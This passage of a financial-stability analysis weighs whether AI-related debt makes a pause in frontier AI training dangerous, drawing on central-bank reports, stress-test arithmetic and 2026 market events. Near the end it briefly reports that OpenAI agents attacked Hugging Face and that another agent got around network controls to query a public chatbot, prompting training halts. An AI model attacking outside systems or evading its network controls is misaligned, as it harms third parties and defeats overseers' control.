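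The scenario is also becoming dated, and its results would probably be somewhat worse if the Bank ran it today. The Bank finished the analysis in late June 2026, and it thought that the modest amount of AI debt outstanding at the start of the year had helped to contain the danger. The five big hyperscalers had only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but by early May they accounted for more than 15% of the year's new issues. In high-yield debt, AI companies made up 1% of the main index but 41% of the year's new borrowing, not counting bonds that replaced older ones. The Bank warned that if AI debt grew as expected, a shock to AI companies would do more harm to lending around the world.

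### The Federal Reserve and the BIS

The Federal Reserve described a similar chain of events in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. According to *聯儲局調查*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, an unexpected fall in corporate earnings could lower share prices, tighten credit and lead companies to cut investment, which would slow the economy. AI investment has been an important source of US growth this year, so the economy would lose some of that support just as credit tightened. Hedge fund borrowing, which is at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, could make the fall in share prices steeper.

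The Fed is less pessimistic about circular financing than the Bank of England is. When a hyperscaler or chip designer guarantees a smaller company's debts, it may be able to absorb a loss that would otherwise reach lenders. But the guarantee also means the large company could lose much more than the debts on its own balance sheet suggest.

The Fed also found strengths elsewhere, judging the banking system sound and resilient, according to a Chinese-language summary, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Household debt is low relative to GDP by past standards, and most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes. In 2008, by contrast, falling house prices hurt both families and the banks that had lent to them. Business development companies, which are funds that lend mostly to smaller firms, were under more strain. Their prices had fallen, and investors were taking money out even though the funds were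 limiting withdrawals.

In September and October the Fed also asked its contacts what worried them most. AI was the most common answer, named by 87%, up from 50% in the survey published in May. That figure combines fear of AI-driven cyberattacks with fear of AI debt and overpriced shares, so it does not mean that 87% expected AI lending to cause a crisis. The contacts thought the worst damage would come from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

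In its June 2026 annual report, the BIS compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms that had also come with hopes of large productivity gains. "These episodes ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions," it wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2026). BIS researchers had warned in January that if a fall in AI investment came with a sharp fall in the stock market, the wider harm could be larger than past booms suggest.

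The BIS was warning of a recession, so this passage supports Sacks's claim about growth more than the claim that a pause would cause a financial crisis. The passage also relies on a comparison with a handful of past booms, and how much they can tell us depends partly on how they were financed. In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that the technology bubble of the late 1990s relied largely on share sales and short-term bank loans, both fragile in a downturn, and that today's buildout is financed differently (Slok 2026). The views are Slok's and not the ECB's, and Apollo lends to the AI industry. But the Bank of England's figures support part of his argument. AI companies' debt has tended to run for more than ten years, so most lenders can't demand their money back as soon as they get nervous.

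Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, opened a February speech, *The world today*, with the International Monetary Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook* update. He welcomed the fact that the world economy had been "remarkably resilient" despite tariffs and other uncertainty about policy (Bailey, 2026). The Bank of England says that AI investment is part of the reason global growth has held up. A pause could reduce that investment, so the world economy may not cope with one as well.

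### How the warnings changed

In October 2025 the Bank of England was worried mainly about share prices. Central Banking's *BoE warns of AI bubble in equity markets* reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called them "stretched" and compared them with levels before the dot-com crash. Robinson's *BOE FPC Highlights Risks From Tech Equities Overvaluation*, published the same day, reported that the risk of a sharp fall had risen.

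By December the Bank was also warning that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets meant a fall in prices could cause losses on loans. It still judged British banks to be well capitalised, and it reduced the capital they had to hold for the first time since the 2008 crisis (The Standard, *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*). Officials probably would not have done this if they had expected a crash within months.

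In spring 2026, AI shares became one of the Bank of England's three main worries, along with government debt and private credit, according to Central Banking. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had begun to stress that several weaknesses might appear at the same time. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee urged investors to test how they would cope with sudden, large price changes.

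The July report included a long section on AI financing, partly because forecasts of spending kept rising. In December, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028 to be less than $600 billion, but by July they expected more than $1 trillion.

On 30 September the Bank went further and said that interconnected weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble. Seers and Milliken (2026), in *Bank of England Sees Growing Risk That Dangers From AI and Debt*, report two reasons: renewed fighting in the conflict with Iran and the rapid growth of AI debt. Morgan Stanley had estimated that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by early September, double the figure for 2025. But the committee noted that markets had stayed orderly when AI shares fell sharply in July, and it did not ask banks to build more capital. By November its main concern had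 become the connections AI financing was creating between markets.

Over the year, the Bank's focus moved from the price of AI shares to the debt used to finance AI, and then to the links between lenders. AI did not cause all of this change. War, energy prices and rising interest rates would have made the Bank more worried even without AI investment.

Bailey's own warnings cover more possibilities than the committee's scenario does. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported his concern that the AI boom could bring market shocks. In a speech published on 9 November, Bailey described four ways in which it could go wrong, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026):

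- Investors may have overestimated the returns, even if AI turns out to be useful.
- The returns may be as large as they hope but arrive later.
- Investors may have priced competing companies as though all of them will win.
- The public may lose trust in AI, which could affect asset values until companies and governments deal with the causes.

He didn't say that AI was a bubble. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he remarked.

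### The senators' letter

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith wrote to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 22 January 2026, urging the government to investigate AI debt. Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators.

The council had already set up a working group in December 2025 to look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient and to monitor risks from the adoption of AI inside and outside finance. The senators wanted the group to open a formal investigation into a different subject, borrowing to build data centres. They asked that the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office with legal power to demand data, collect information from banks, insurers and private credit funds. They wanted confirmation by 13 February that the investigation had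 started.

Their letter contains one of the clearest descriptions of how AI debt might lead to a full financial crisis:

1. AI revenue grows too slowly, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave can't repay their loans.
2. Private credit funds and other lenders take losses.
3. Investors lower their expectations for the whole industry, so AI shares and bonds fall in value.
4. Those who provide short-term money to the exposed lenders ask for it back, and the lenders sell assets in a hurry.
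5. Credit shrinks across the economy, and businesses with no connection to AI cut jobs.

The senators showed that these events could happen but not that they were likely. Some of their evidence shows large differences between borrowers. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $640,000 a year. A few weeks later, the same cover for Microsoft cost about $34,000. Both prices had risen, but investors clearly didn't think the two companies would fail together.

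Their revenue figures are also out of date. They cited an estimate that AI companies would take in just $60 billion in 2025, after spending $400 billion on infrastructure. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in revenue at a rate of about $68 billion a year. Spending has also grown very fast, so the investment still may not pay off, but the higher revenue makes the first step on the list less likely than it looked in January.

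The Fed's November report has since covered much of what the senators wanted to know, including the size of the public debt, the guarantees and the largest banks' exposure. It is a regular report that the Fed publishes twice a year, not the investigation the senators asked for. The Fed still finds private loans hard to measure, and the Office of Financial Research could help by using its power to demand data.

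The senators saw the debt as a reason for closer supervision and were alarmed that some companies seemed to be preparing to seek a bailout. They did not suggest that the government should protect AI companies from a slowdown.

### How much of this applies to a pause?

None of these scenarios starts with a deliberate pause. The Bank of England's July report considers shortages of chips and power, models that are too unreliable or expensive, slow adoption by businesses, and a loss of outside funding. The Fed's and the senators' scenarios start with weak earnings or revenue, and the BIS's starts with a fall in investment. The loss of public trust that Bailey describes comes closest, since a serious accident might cause both that and an order to stop training.

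A fall in prices caused by a pause would have much the same effects as one with another cause. A hedge fund that has lost half its money has to sell bonds whatever caused the loss. Hyperscalers would still need lenders to refinance them, because their investments leave them with less and less spare cash. Weak borrowers would still have reason to draw on their credit lines before they fell behind on payments, which is the danger the Chicago Fed describes for banks.

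The Bank's scenario can therefore give a rough estimate of the economic damage from a pause, for an assumed initial shock. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause took 20% off US share prices and added 1.5 percentage points to credit spreads. If the damage shrank in proportion to the shock, UK GDP would fall by a little under 1 percentage point. The damage may not be proportional in practice, especially in a panic, but a smaller shock should normally do less harm.

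The Bank's staff chose the 45% figure for a scenario in which investors learn that AI is worth less than they thought and the disappointment lasts, so it isn't a forecast of what a pause would do. In a pause, existing models would be as useful as before, and customers who couldn't get enough computing would still want it. Investors would also know that progress might resume in a year or two.

The Bank of England's 2025 staff article *All chips in!* explains that expected earnings across the industry, from chipmakers to data-centre operators, depend on "the future trajectory of AI progress and adoption". A pause would stop much of the progress, but adoption could continue. Weak demand would hurt adoption directly, which is worse for borrowers relying on income from today's models to repay loans.

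In other ways a pause could hurt investors more than weak earnings would, because it would affect every frontier lab at once. Investors might also sell because they fear that the next order would restrict the use of existing models.

The official analysis of government bonds is probably what should most worry someone planning a pause. The Bank says investors expect growth from AI to make government debts easier to manage. If they stopped expecting this, they might demand higher interest from heavily indebted governments. A two-year delay shouldn't change the outlook much for a 30-year bond, but an indefinite halt might. Interest rates on government debt in several rich countries are already near their highest in two decades. The Bank's fairly calm conclusion in July also relied on government bond markets continuing to work.

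The warning about investment also applies to a pause. If labs stopped training and hyperscalers responded by cancelling data centres, builders and equipment makers would lose the same orders as in an ordinary bust. This could happen even if every existing loan were repaid, so a recession is easier to imagine than a financial crisis.

Central banks have also identified a financial danger that a pause might reduce and that the "too big to pause" argument leaves out. In November the Bank of England wrote that more sophisticated agents, more capable open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and recent failures to control AI systems were making cyberattacks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Its July report describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a difficult software-analysis task that took a human expert about 12 hours. A pause would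 not remove existing models, but it would give banks more time to repair their systems before attackers got better models.

In an article published with the September record, Bailey asked for rigorous testing of AI models before and after release, and wrote that "establishing credible points of intervention must come first", ahead of formal regulation. He has not called for a pause, but he evidently doesn't think AI's importance to financial markets is a reason to leave the labs alone.

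## Could banks and investors absorb the losses?

Losses on AI loans are supposed to fall first on hyperscalers, then on shareholders, junior lenders (who have agreed to be repaid last) and investors in private credit funds, and only then on banks. Large American banks could probably absorb a direct loss of $75 billion without much difficulty. They are less well protected against a panic, in which lenders pull their money out of funds and companies before anyone knows how big the losses are.

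### Who loses first

Hyperscalers rent many of the data centres and guarantee the rent on others, so lenders can often seek payment from them if an AI lab runs out of money. Hepp finds that hyperscalers' capital spending is only now overtaking their operating cash flow, which suggests that their operations generate something like $700 billion a year before capital spending. Halving that spending, from roughly $760 billion a year, would free about $380 billion a year.

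They couldn't use all of that money to protect lenders, because they have already signed contracts for much of what they plan to buy. The Bank of England also expects their free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) to keep shrinking. Oracle is much weaker than the rest, as Patterson and Mallaby point out in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in its 2026 financial year, and in July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk.

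Oracle is also becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the main index of high-grade corporate bonds. If S&P and its rivals cut Oracle's rating again, funds that can hold only high-grade bonds would have to sell their Oracle bonds, even if the company had made every payment.

Shareholders bear the next losses. AI-related companies lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November without causing a banking crisis, which shows that shareholders can absorb large losses. But the owners of a particular data centre may have supplied very little of its funding. Hyperion's owners supplied only about a tenth, so if Meta failed to honour its guarantee, the bondholders would start to lose money once the project's value had fallen by more than about 10%.

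Junior lenders protect senior ones in the same way. In the Apollo and Blackstone deal to buy chips for Anthropic, investors in the riskiest slice put up $4.5 billion of the roughly $35 billion in debt. They would bear all losses up to about 13% of the debt.

Private credit funds can usually wait for a troubled borrower to recover, because many of them lock up their investors' money for years. Funds that take money from ordinary savers are more exposed to withdrawals, but they can limit them, as some did in 2026. These limits keep a fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but savers who need the cash may have to sell something else to get it.

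These funds have also borrowed much less than the investment banks that failed in 2008. Slok, the Apollo economist, told Patterson and Mallaby that Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch had leverage of more than 30 times. He said banks today have leverage of about 10 times, and business development companies, which have a legal limit of two, are between one and two.

At that limit, a fund has borrowed $2 for every $1 from its investors. Its $3 of loans would have to lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything. An investment bank with leverage of 30 could survive a fall of only about 3% in the value of its assets. If both owned nothing but AI loans and those loans lost 15% of their value, the fund's investors would lose 45% of their money and its lenders would lose nothing, while the investment bank would lose more than four times its capital.

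This arithmetic is less reliable because borrowing can occur at several levels. A pension fund might borrow to invest in a private credit fund, which borrows from a bank to lend to a data-centre company that has put up only a tenth of the money itself. Patterson notes that nobody knows for sure how much leverage there is outside the banks.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that much private credit comes from the public through retirement accounts, life insurance and pensions. A financial system can absorb a loss without a crisis by making millions of people's pensions slightly smaller, though that may be unfair.

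### What the bank stress tests cover

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much banks would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve's test in June 2026 covered 32 large banks. It assumed that unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026). The banks would lose $708 billion over nine quarters in this scenario, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026).

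The main measure of a bank's strength is its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank as a percentage of its assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. At the end of 2025 the 32 banks had a combined ratio of 12.8%, or about $1.6 trillion of capital against $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets. In the test the ratio fell to a low of 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. The legal minimum is 4.5%, although large banks must hold several percentage points more to pay dividends freely.

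The banks got through mainly because they would still have been earning money. The Fed projected that they would earn $719 billion before loan losses over the nine quarters, just enough to cover all their losses.

Terris and Shahbaz (2026) report that the fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in any test for at least seven years. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show that the improvement since 2025 came mostly from higher projected interest income, while loan losses made the result slightly worse. The smaller fall therefore doesn't mean that the banks' loans had become safer.

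The published results have no separate category for AI debt. A loan to a cloud company would probably count as a business loan, and a loan to a data-centre developer as commercial property. The Fed projected losses of 9.0% on business loans and 8.8% on commercial property loans in the United States. The test therefore includes loans to AI companies, but it modelled a general recession, in which credit cards caused the largest losses ($203 billion). The Fed did not test what would happen if several AI labs stopped paying for their computing at once.

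The Bank of England's tests leave a similar gap. Its staff found that a 45% fall in US share prices would do no more economic damage than the scenarios in past tests, but that comparison did not include an estimate of what British banks would lose on AI loans.

British banks have a fair amount of capital. The Bank of England's benchmark for major banks' capital requirements is a CET1 ratio of about 11%, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), and banks tend to hold more than required. But they may soon hold less, because proposals published in November would reduce the major banks' requirements by about half a percentage point on a slightly broader measure of capital, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that going much further "would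 risk financial instability".

### A $300 billion loss

Suppose that AI companies and data-centre owners owe $2 trillion. Borrowers default on 30% of it, and lenders eventually lose half of the money in default. If banks bear a quarter of the total loss, they lose

$2 trillion × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25 = $75 billion.

The whole loss is $300 billion, and investors other than banks bear the remaining $225 billion.

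These assumptions are fairly harsh. The Fed and Hepp each put the existing debt at about $1.1 trillion, so $2 trillion leaves room for private loans they missed and for another year of borrowing. About half of the debt in Hepp's estimate is ordinary hyperscaler bonds, which are unlikely to default. If the $2 trillion had the same mix and those bonds were safe, borrowers would have to default on nearly 60% of the rest for the overall default rate to reach 30%. Lenders would lose half their money only if many data centres stood empty for years. Lower rents alone might cost them a tenth or less.

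A $75 billion loss would be less than 5% of the 32 American banks' capital and about a tenth of their losses in the Fed's stress test. It would also be slightly less than the Fed expected them to earn, before loan losses, in an average quarter of the test's hypothetical recession. Even if these banks bore the whole loss and foreign banks bore none, their combined CET1 ratio would fall only from 12.8% to 12.2%.

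The results are worse under other assumptions. The table leaves out taxes and new profits. Its last column subtracts another 1.6 percentage points, as though the AI losses came on top of the Fed's hypothetical recession. This counts some losses twice, because the Fed's test already includes defaults by AI companies.

| Assumptions | Banks lose | CET1 ratio | With the Fed's recession too |
|---|---|---|---|
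| The example above | $75 billion | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Lenders lose a tenth of defaulted loans, not half | $15 billion | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| Banks bear half of the loss | $150 billion | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Half of the debt defaults, lenders lose 60% of it, and banks bear half | $300 billion | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Same rates as the example, but debt of $5 trillion | $188 billion | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Debt of $5 trillion, half defaults, lenders lose 60%, and banks bear half | $750 billion | 6.8% | 5.2% |

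Direct losses alone would have to be enormous to make the banking system insolvent. The 32 banks could lose a little over $1 trillion before their combined ratio fell to 4.5%. For losses on $2 trillion of debt to reach that level, lenders would have to lose more than half of what they were owed, and banks would have to bear the entire loss.

But banks would probably cut back on lending to good customers long before they reached 4.5%. If they started at 10%, which is a guess, they could lose about $350 billion before cutting back without a recession, but only about $150 billion in the Fed's recession. They would lose that $150 billion in the example if they bore half of the losses instead of a quarter.

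Banks could bear a large share of the losses. The Fed found that the largest banks had close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, about half of the $2 trillion in the example. But some of that is lending to technology giants, and banks tend to be among the first to be repaid. A quarter therefore seems a more reasonable guess for their share than a half, though neither the Fed nor anyone else has published a figure.

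A pause in 2027 would probably be much easier for the financial system to withstand than one in 2030, unless AI companies slow their borrowing. Judge writes in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that on current trends AI data-centre debt will exceed mortgage debt by the end of the decade. Trends like that rarely continue, but if this one did, AI debt would pass $10 trillion, since American mortgage debt is already well above that. At the default and loss rates in the example, banks would lose $375 billion on $10 trillion of AI debt.

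### Losses that arrive together

A single bank could lose much more than the average. If five banks with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets each shared the entire $75 billion loss equally, each would lose $15 billion, and its CET1 ratio would fall by nearly four percentage points. Banks also differ greatly in strength. In the Fed's stress test, First Citizens' CET1 ratio fell to 6.7%, while Charles Schwab's never went below 30%.

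Shared customers also make large losses more likely than a bank might expect. Suppose a bank has lent to ten data-centre owners, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 600. If all ten owners rent to the same lab and depend on it completely, there is a 10% chance that all ten default together. The average number of defaults is one in both cases, but the bank needs far more capital to be safe in the second.

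The Bank of England has told financial firms that they may need to rethink how far the prices of different assets would fall together. For example, technology companies and the utilities that supply them used to have little in common, but both now depend on demand for data centres. A pause would be an extreme example of a shock that affects both.

Some banks have paid other investors to take on their risk, but this may protect them less than it appears. In a "significant risk transfer", a bank keeps a group of loans and a fund promises to cover part of the losses. Major British banks have done this for about 4% of their loans. So far, British regulators have approved only deals in which the fund hands over the money upfront, so the bank doesn't have to trust the fund to pay later.

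Even then, some of the risk can return to the bank if it lent the investor some of the money. Suppose a fund gives a bank £80 million to cover losses on a group of loans, but it borrowed £50 million of that from the same bank. If the loans lose £80 million, the bank keeps the fund's money, but the fund can't repay its debt, so the bank still loses £50 million. The Bank of England is also concerned that banks may be unable to renew these arrangements in a crisis, when they most need them.

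While taking these losses, banks would also have to lend more to AI companies that drew on their credit lines. The Chicago Fed counted about $300 billion in undrawn lines to these companies in late 2025. If the companies drew all of it, the 32 banks' combined ratio would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points, because the banks would have more loans and the same capital. If the banks then lost 15% of the new lending, the extra $45 billion in losses, added to the $75 billion, would leave the ratio at about 11.6%. That would be a minor problem for the banking system as a whole, though the lines could cause more trouble for a bank that had promised many of them.

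### Runs on lenders that aren't banks

The arithmetic so far has a serious limitation. A similar calculation in July 2007 would have suggested that the financial system could cope, a little over a year before Lehman Brothers collapsed. That July, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told senators that some estimates of losses on subprime mortgages were between $50 billion and $100 billion, which is about the same as the banks' loss in the example.

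Part of the mistake was to greatly underestimate mortgage losses. But the crisis also spread because lenders had funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and could not borrow more when others began to doubt them.

Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this could happen again with AI. He expects something closer to 2007, when investors stopped providing short-term money to lenders outside the regulated banks, than to the 1930s, when ordinary depositors queued outside banks. Lenders that lost this funding would then have to sell what they owned in a falling market.

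A hypothetical fund shows how a run can make a small loss much bigger. It owns $10 billion of data-centre loans that will eventually pay back $9.5 billion. Its investors put in $2 billion, and it borrowed the other $8 billion from lenders who can ask for their money back every 90 days.

If those lenders renew, the investors lose $0.5 billion and no one else loses anything. If the lenders instead hear that AI labs have stopped training and refuse to renew, the fund has 90 days to sell all of its loans. Buyers will pay only 75 cents on the dollar, so the fund raises $7.5 billion. The investors lose their entire $2 billion, and the lenders lose $0.5 billion. The data centres earn the same amount in both cases, but the total loss grows from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

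The sale can also hurt funds that did nothing wrong. Another fund with similar loans may have to value them at the lower sale price, which could breach the terms of its own borrowing and force it to sell too.

Slok responds that the lenders behind data centres have mostly raised long-term money. Life insurers, for instance, owe their customers annuity payments over 20 or 30 years, so they don't need to sell a data-centre bond just because its price has fallen for six months. The Bank of England's finding that AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years doesn't support this point, because it concerns the risk that the companies issuing the debt will have to repay early. An investor who bought a ten-year bond with money borrowed for 90 days isn't protected by the bond's long term.

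Whether Judge or Slok is right depends mostly on how much AI debt belongs to investors who have borrowed short-term, and nobody has published that number. The leverage figures support Slok's view, since a fund with $1 of debt for each $1 of its investors' money can repay all its lenders even if it sells everything for half price. But a run might start among hedge funds that use a strategy called the basis trade, in which they borrow heavily to profit from tiny differences between the prices of government bonds and of contracts to buy them later. Slok told Patterson and Mallaby that there is "a lot more leverage" in this strategy, and he estimates that these funds hold almost 10% of all US government bonds.

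If investors sold government bonds to cover losses on AI, they could disturb a market in which other funds have borrowed far more than any data-centre lender has. Those funds borrow to make basis trades, which are unrelated to AI.

Insurers are less likely to suffer a run, but concentrated investments can still get them into trouble. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and owes its customers $92 billion, leaving $8 billion of capital. If a tenth of its assets are AI loans and those loans lose 15% of their value, it loses $1.5 billion, or about a fifth of its capital. If half of its assets are AI loans, the same fall loses it $7.5 billion and leaves it almost insolvent. Customers can often cash in a policy early by paying a charge, so an insurer in that position might have to sell assets to pay them.

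Central banks can also lend to solvent institutions that run short of cash. The Federal Reserve supported money-market funds at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Judge expects it would come under great pressure to do the same for the lenders that finance AI. But Judge warns that AI is even less popular than Wall Street was in 2007, and that rescuing both would probably destroy what is left of the Fed's independence.

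This is a good reason to dislike a rescue, but it also implies that the Fed could stop the panic if it chose to. A fund that is short of cash because its lenders are frightened needs only a loan. But if its data centres will never earn enough to repay what it owes, a loan from the Fed would only delay the loss or pass it to the public.

### What 2000 and 2008 have in common with AI

The crash in internet and telecom companies that began in 2000 destroyed much wealth without bringing down the banks. Ramzanali writes that the American stock market lost $8.3 trillion and that the Nasdaq index fell by 80% and took 15 years to return to its peak. About 4,800 internet companies, out of perhaps 7,000 to 10,000, had disappeared by mid-2003, and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. The 2001 recession was nonetheless mild.

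The 2008 crisis was much worse. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs, 10 million lost their homes, and household wealth fell by $17 trillion, or 26%.

| | 2000–2002 | 2008 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fell in value, or might | Technology shares and telecom networks | Houses and mortgage bonds | AI shares, data centres and chips |
| Where most of the money came from | Shareholders, with heavy borrowing by telecom companies | Mortgage lenders | Companies' own cash for about half, with most of the rest from lenders |
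| Leverage of the key lenders | Moderate at most banks | Over 30 at the weakest investment banks | About 10 at banks, one to two at business development companies |
| Households' part in it | Owned shares | Owned homes and owed mortgages | Own shares, and lend through pensions and insurance |

Debt by itself doesn't explain the difference. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and many failed when customers didn't appear. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time. The telecom companies' lenders lost a lot of money, but most could afford the losses and didn't have to sell everything at once. In 2008 the lenders themselves had borrowed too much, often through overnight loans, against the same kind of asset.

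In these respects, AI today looks more like the telecom boom than the housing boom, but it is much bigger than the telecom boom was. Slok says that investment in fibre-optic networks grew from about 0.5% of GDP to 1.2% at its peak, and he expects data-centre investment to grow from about 1% now to 3%. A sudden stop would therefore harm builders and suppliers more than the telecom bust did in 2001, even if every bank survived.

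Ramzanali argues that an AI crash could look more like 2008 because of the amount of money involved, the growing use of special-purpose vehicles and asset-backed securities, and the stakes that AI, cloud and chip companies hold in one another. He is right that investors can't see all the connections, and in 2008 that kind of doubt made people distrust sound banks along with bad ones.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites an analyst who called the AI bubble 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the 2008 housing bubble. Those comparisons use a broad economic measure, not a count of loans, so they are a poor guide to what lenders might lose. His March 2026 paper also compares trillions of dollars of planned spending with the labs' 2025 revenue, and their revenue has since grown several times over.

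Two crashes are not much evidence, but *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economic historians Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, examines many more. It uses records of share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 countries over about 140 years. The paper defines a bubble as a rise in inflation-adjusted prices unusually far above their long-term trend, followed by a fall of more than 15% within three years. It compares bubbles that came with rapid growth in bank lending to those that didn't.

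Bubbles were more likely to end in a financial crisis when lending had grown quickly, and the recessions that followed were deeper and the recoveries slower. Share-price bubbles without a credit boom did much less harm. House-price bubbles financed by borrowing did the most.

Their result supports part of the "too big to pause" argument, because it suggests an AI crash would do more damage after several years of heavy borrowing than in 2024, when hyperscalers paid for nearly everything themselves. It also suggests AI should be less dangerous than housing was. But data centres didn't exist for most of the 140 years, so history can't show how a boom in them would end. Countries with credit booms may also have had other problems that made their recessions worse.

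A more specific difficulty in applying their work to AI is that they measured credit by bank lending, whereas bond investors and private credit funds provide much of the money for data centres. By their measure, AI could look like a boom funded by shareholders even as companies borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars. This kind of borrowing is safer than the kind they studied if the danger is that banks run out of capital, because bond investors and credit funds take the losses first. But if the danger is that borrowers can't repay or refinance, a bond can do as much damage as a bank loan.

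AI financing therefore falls somewhere between the telecom boom and the housing boom, and is currently closer to telecom. It would become more like 2008 if debt kept growing faster than revenue, or if the funds that hold that debt came to rely on short-term borrowing. The amount of debt is fairly easy to track, at least for public bonds. Short-term borrowing by funds is much harder to see, but in July the Bank of England was running an exercise to find out how trouble might spread through private credit and other private markets. Its results should help show whether Judge or Slok better describes how these lenders would behave in a panic.

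## How did markets react to the 2026 slowdown calls and the fall in AI lending?

Nobody has tried an industry-wide pause, so the best evidence on how markets would react comes from smaller events. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its training, the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown, and AI companies' borrowing fell by 80% between June and September. Chip shares dropped after the September calls, and several weak borrowers were in serious trouble by October. These events didn't set off a wider financial panic, but an industry-wide pause would be a much bigger shock.

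### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and it shut them down. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, and restarted them one by one as it made them safer. When it published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued.

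*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety. The company kept working on products for customers, so its income was never in danger. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Outside experts guessed that it had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack, a tiny sum for a company with its budget.

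Share prices fell on the day of the announcement, but probably for other reasons. Forlini's story appeared at 2:33 p.m. in New York, about an hour and a half before trading ended. The S&P 500 closed down 0.7% and the Nasdaq 1.3%. The slide had begun before the news, since this was the S&P's third straight small loss after a record high the previous Thursday, according to AP's *Sinking AI stocks pull Wall Street further from its record* (2026). In *美股收盘：AI牛股集体重挫，医药、红利、软件板块逆势走强* (2026), the Chinese financial news service 财联社 blamed a sharp reversal in South Korean shares, the conflict in the Middle East and worries about government bonds.

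The moves in individual stocks don't suggest that OpenAI was the cause either. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, rose 0.3%, while Meta, a competitor, fell 4.5%. The next day, the first full session after the announcement, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both gained 0.2%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026) attributed the gains to good company profits and a US Treasury move to calm the bond market.

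Lenders didn't visibly react. Judging by the figures in *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026), companies sold more than $46 billion of AI-related debt in August, even though the industry's best-known company had just stopped a training run. That was less than in June or July, but still a large amount.

This calm is limited evidence of how markets would react to a wider halt, because only one lab had stopped and its rivals were free to carry on. Investors also heard about the pause gradually. Altman had already said in late July that the breach forced OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI didn't tell Reuters when the slowdown began (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026), but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two weeks from late July, so they were over or nearly over when OpenAI announced them.

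The second halt is a slightly better test because investors learned of it while it was happening. On 20 September another agent got around OpenAI's network controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. Five days later the company disclosed this and said it had again stopped training its most advanced models. It restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So for four weeks the public had good reason to think that OpenAI's frontier training had stopped indefinitely.

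The S&P 500 stood at about 7,715 in late October, 1.3% above its close on 14 September. Too much else happened in those six weeks to isolate the halt's effect on prices, but it evidently didn't cause a crash.

### Monday 14 September

Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out on a Saturday, so investors could first trade on it the following Monday. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% that day, the Nasdaq 0.56% and the Dow Jones index 0.29%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

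Companies that sell AI hardware did much worse. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, its competitor AMD 4%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories, fell 6%. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell about 10% in Tokyo, though The News International reported 13%.

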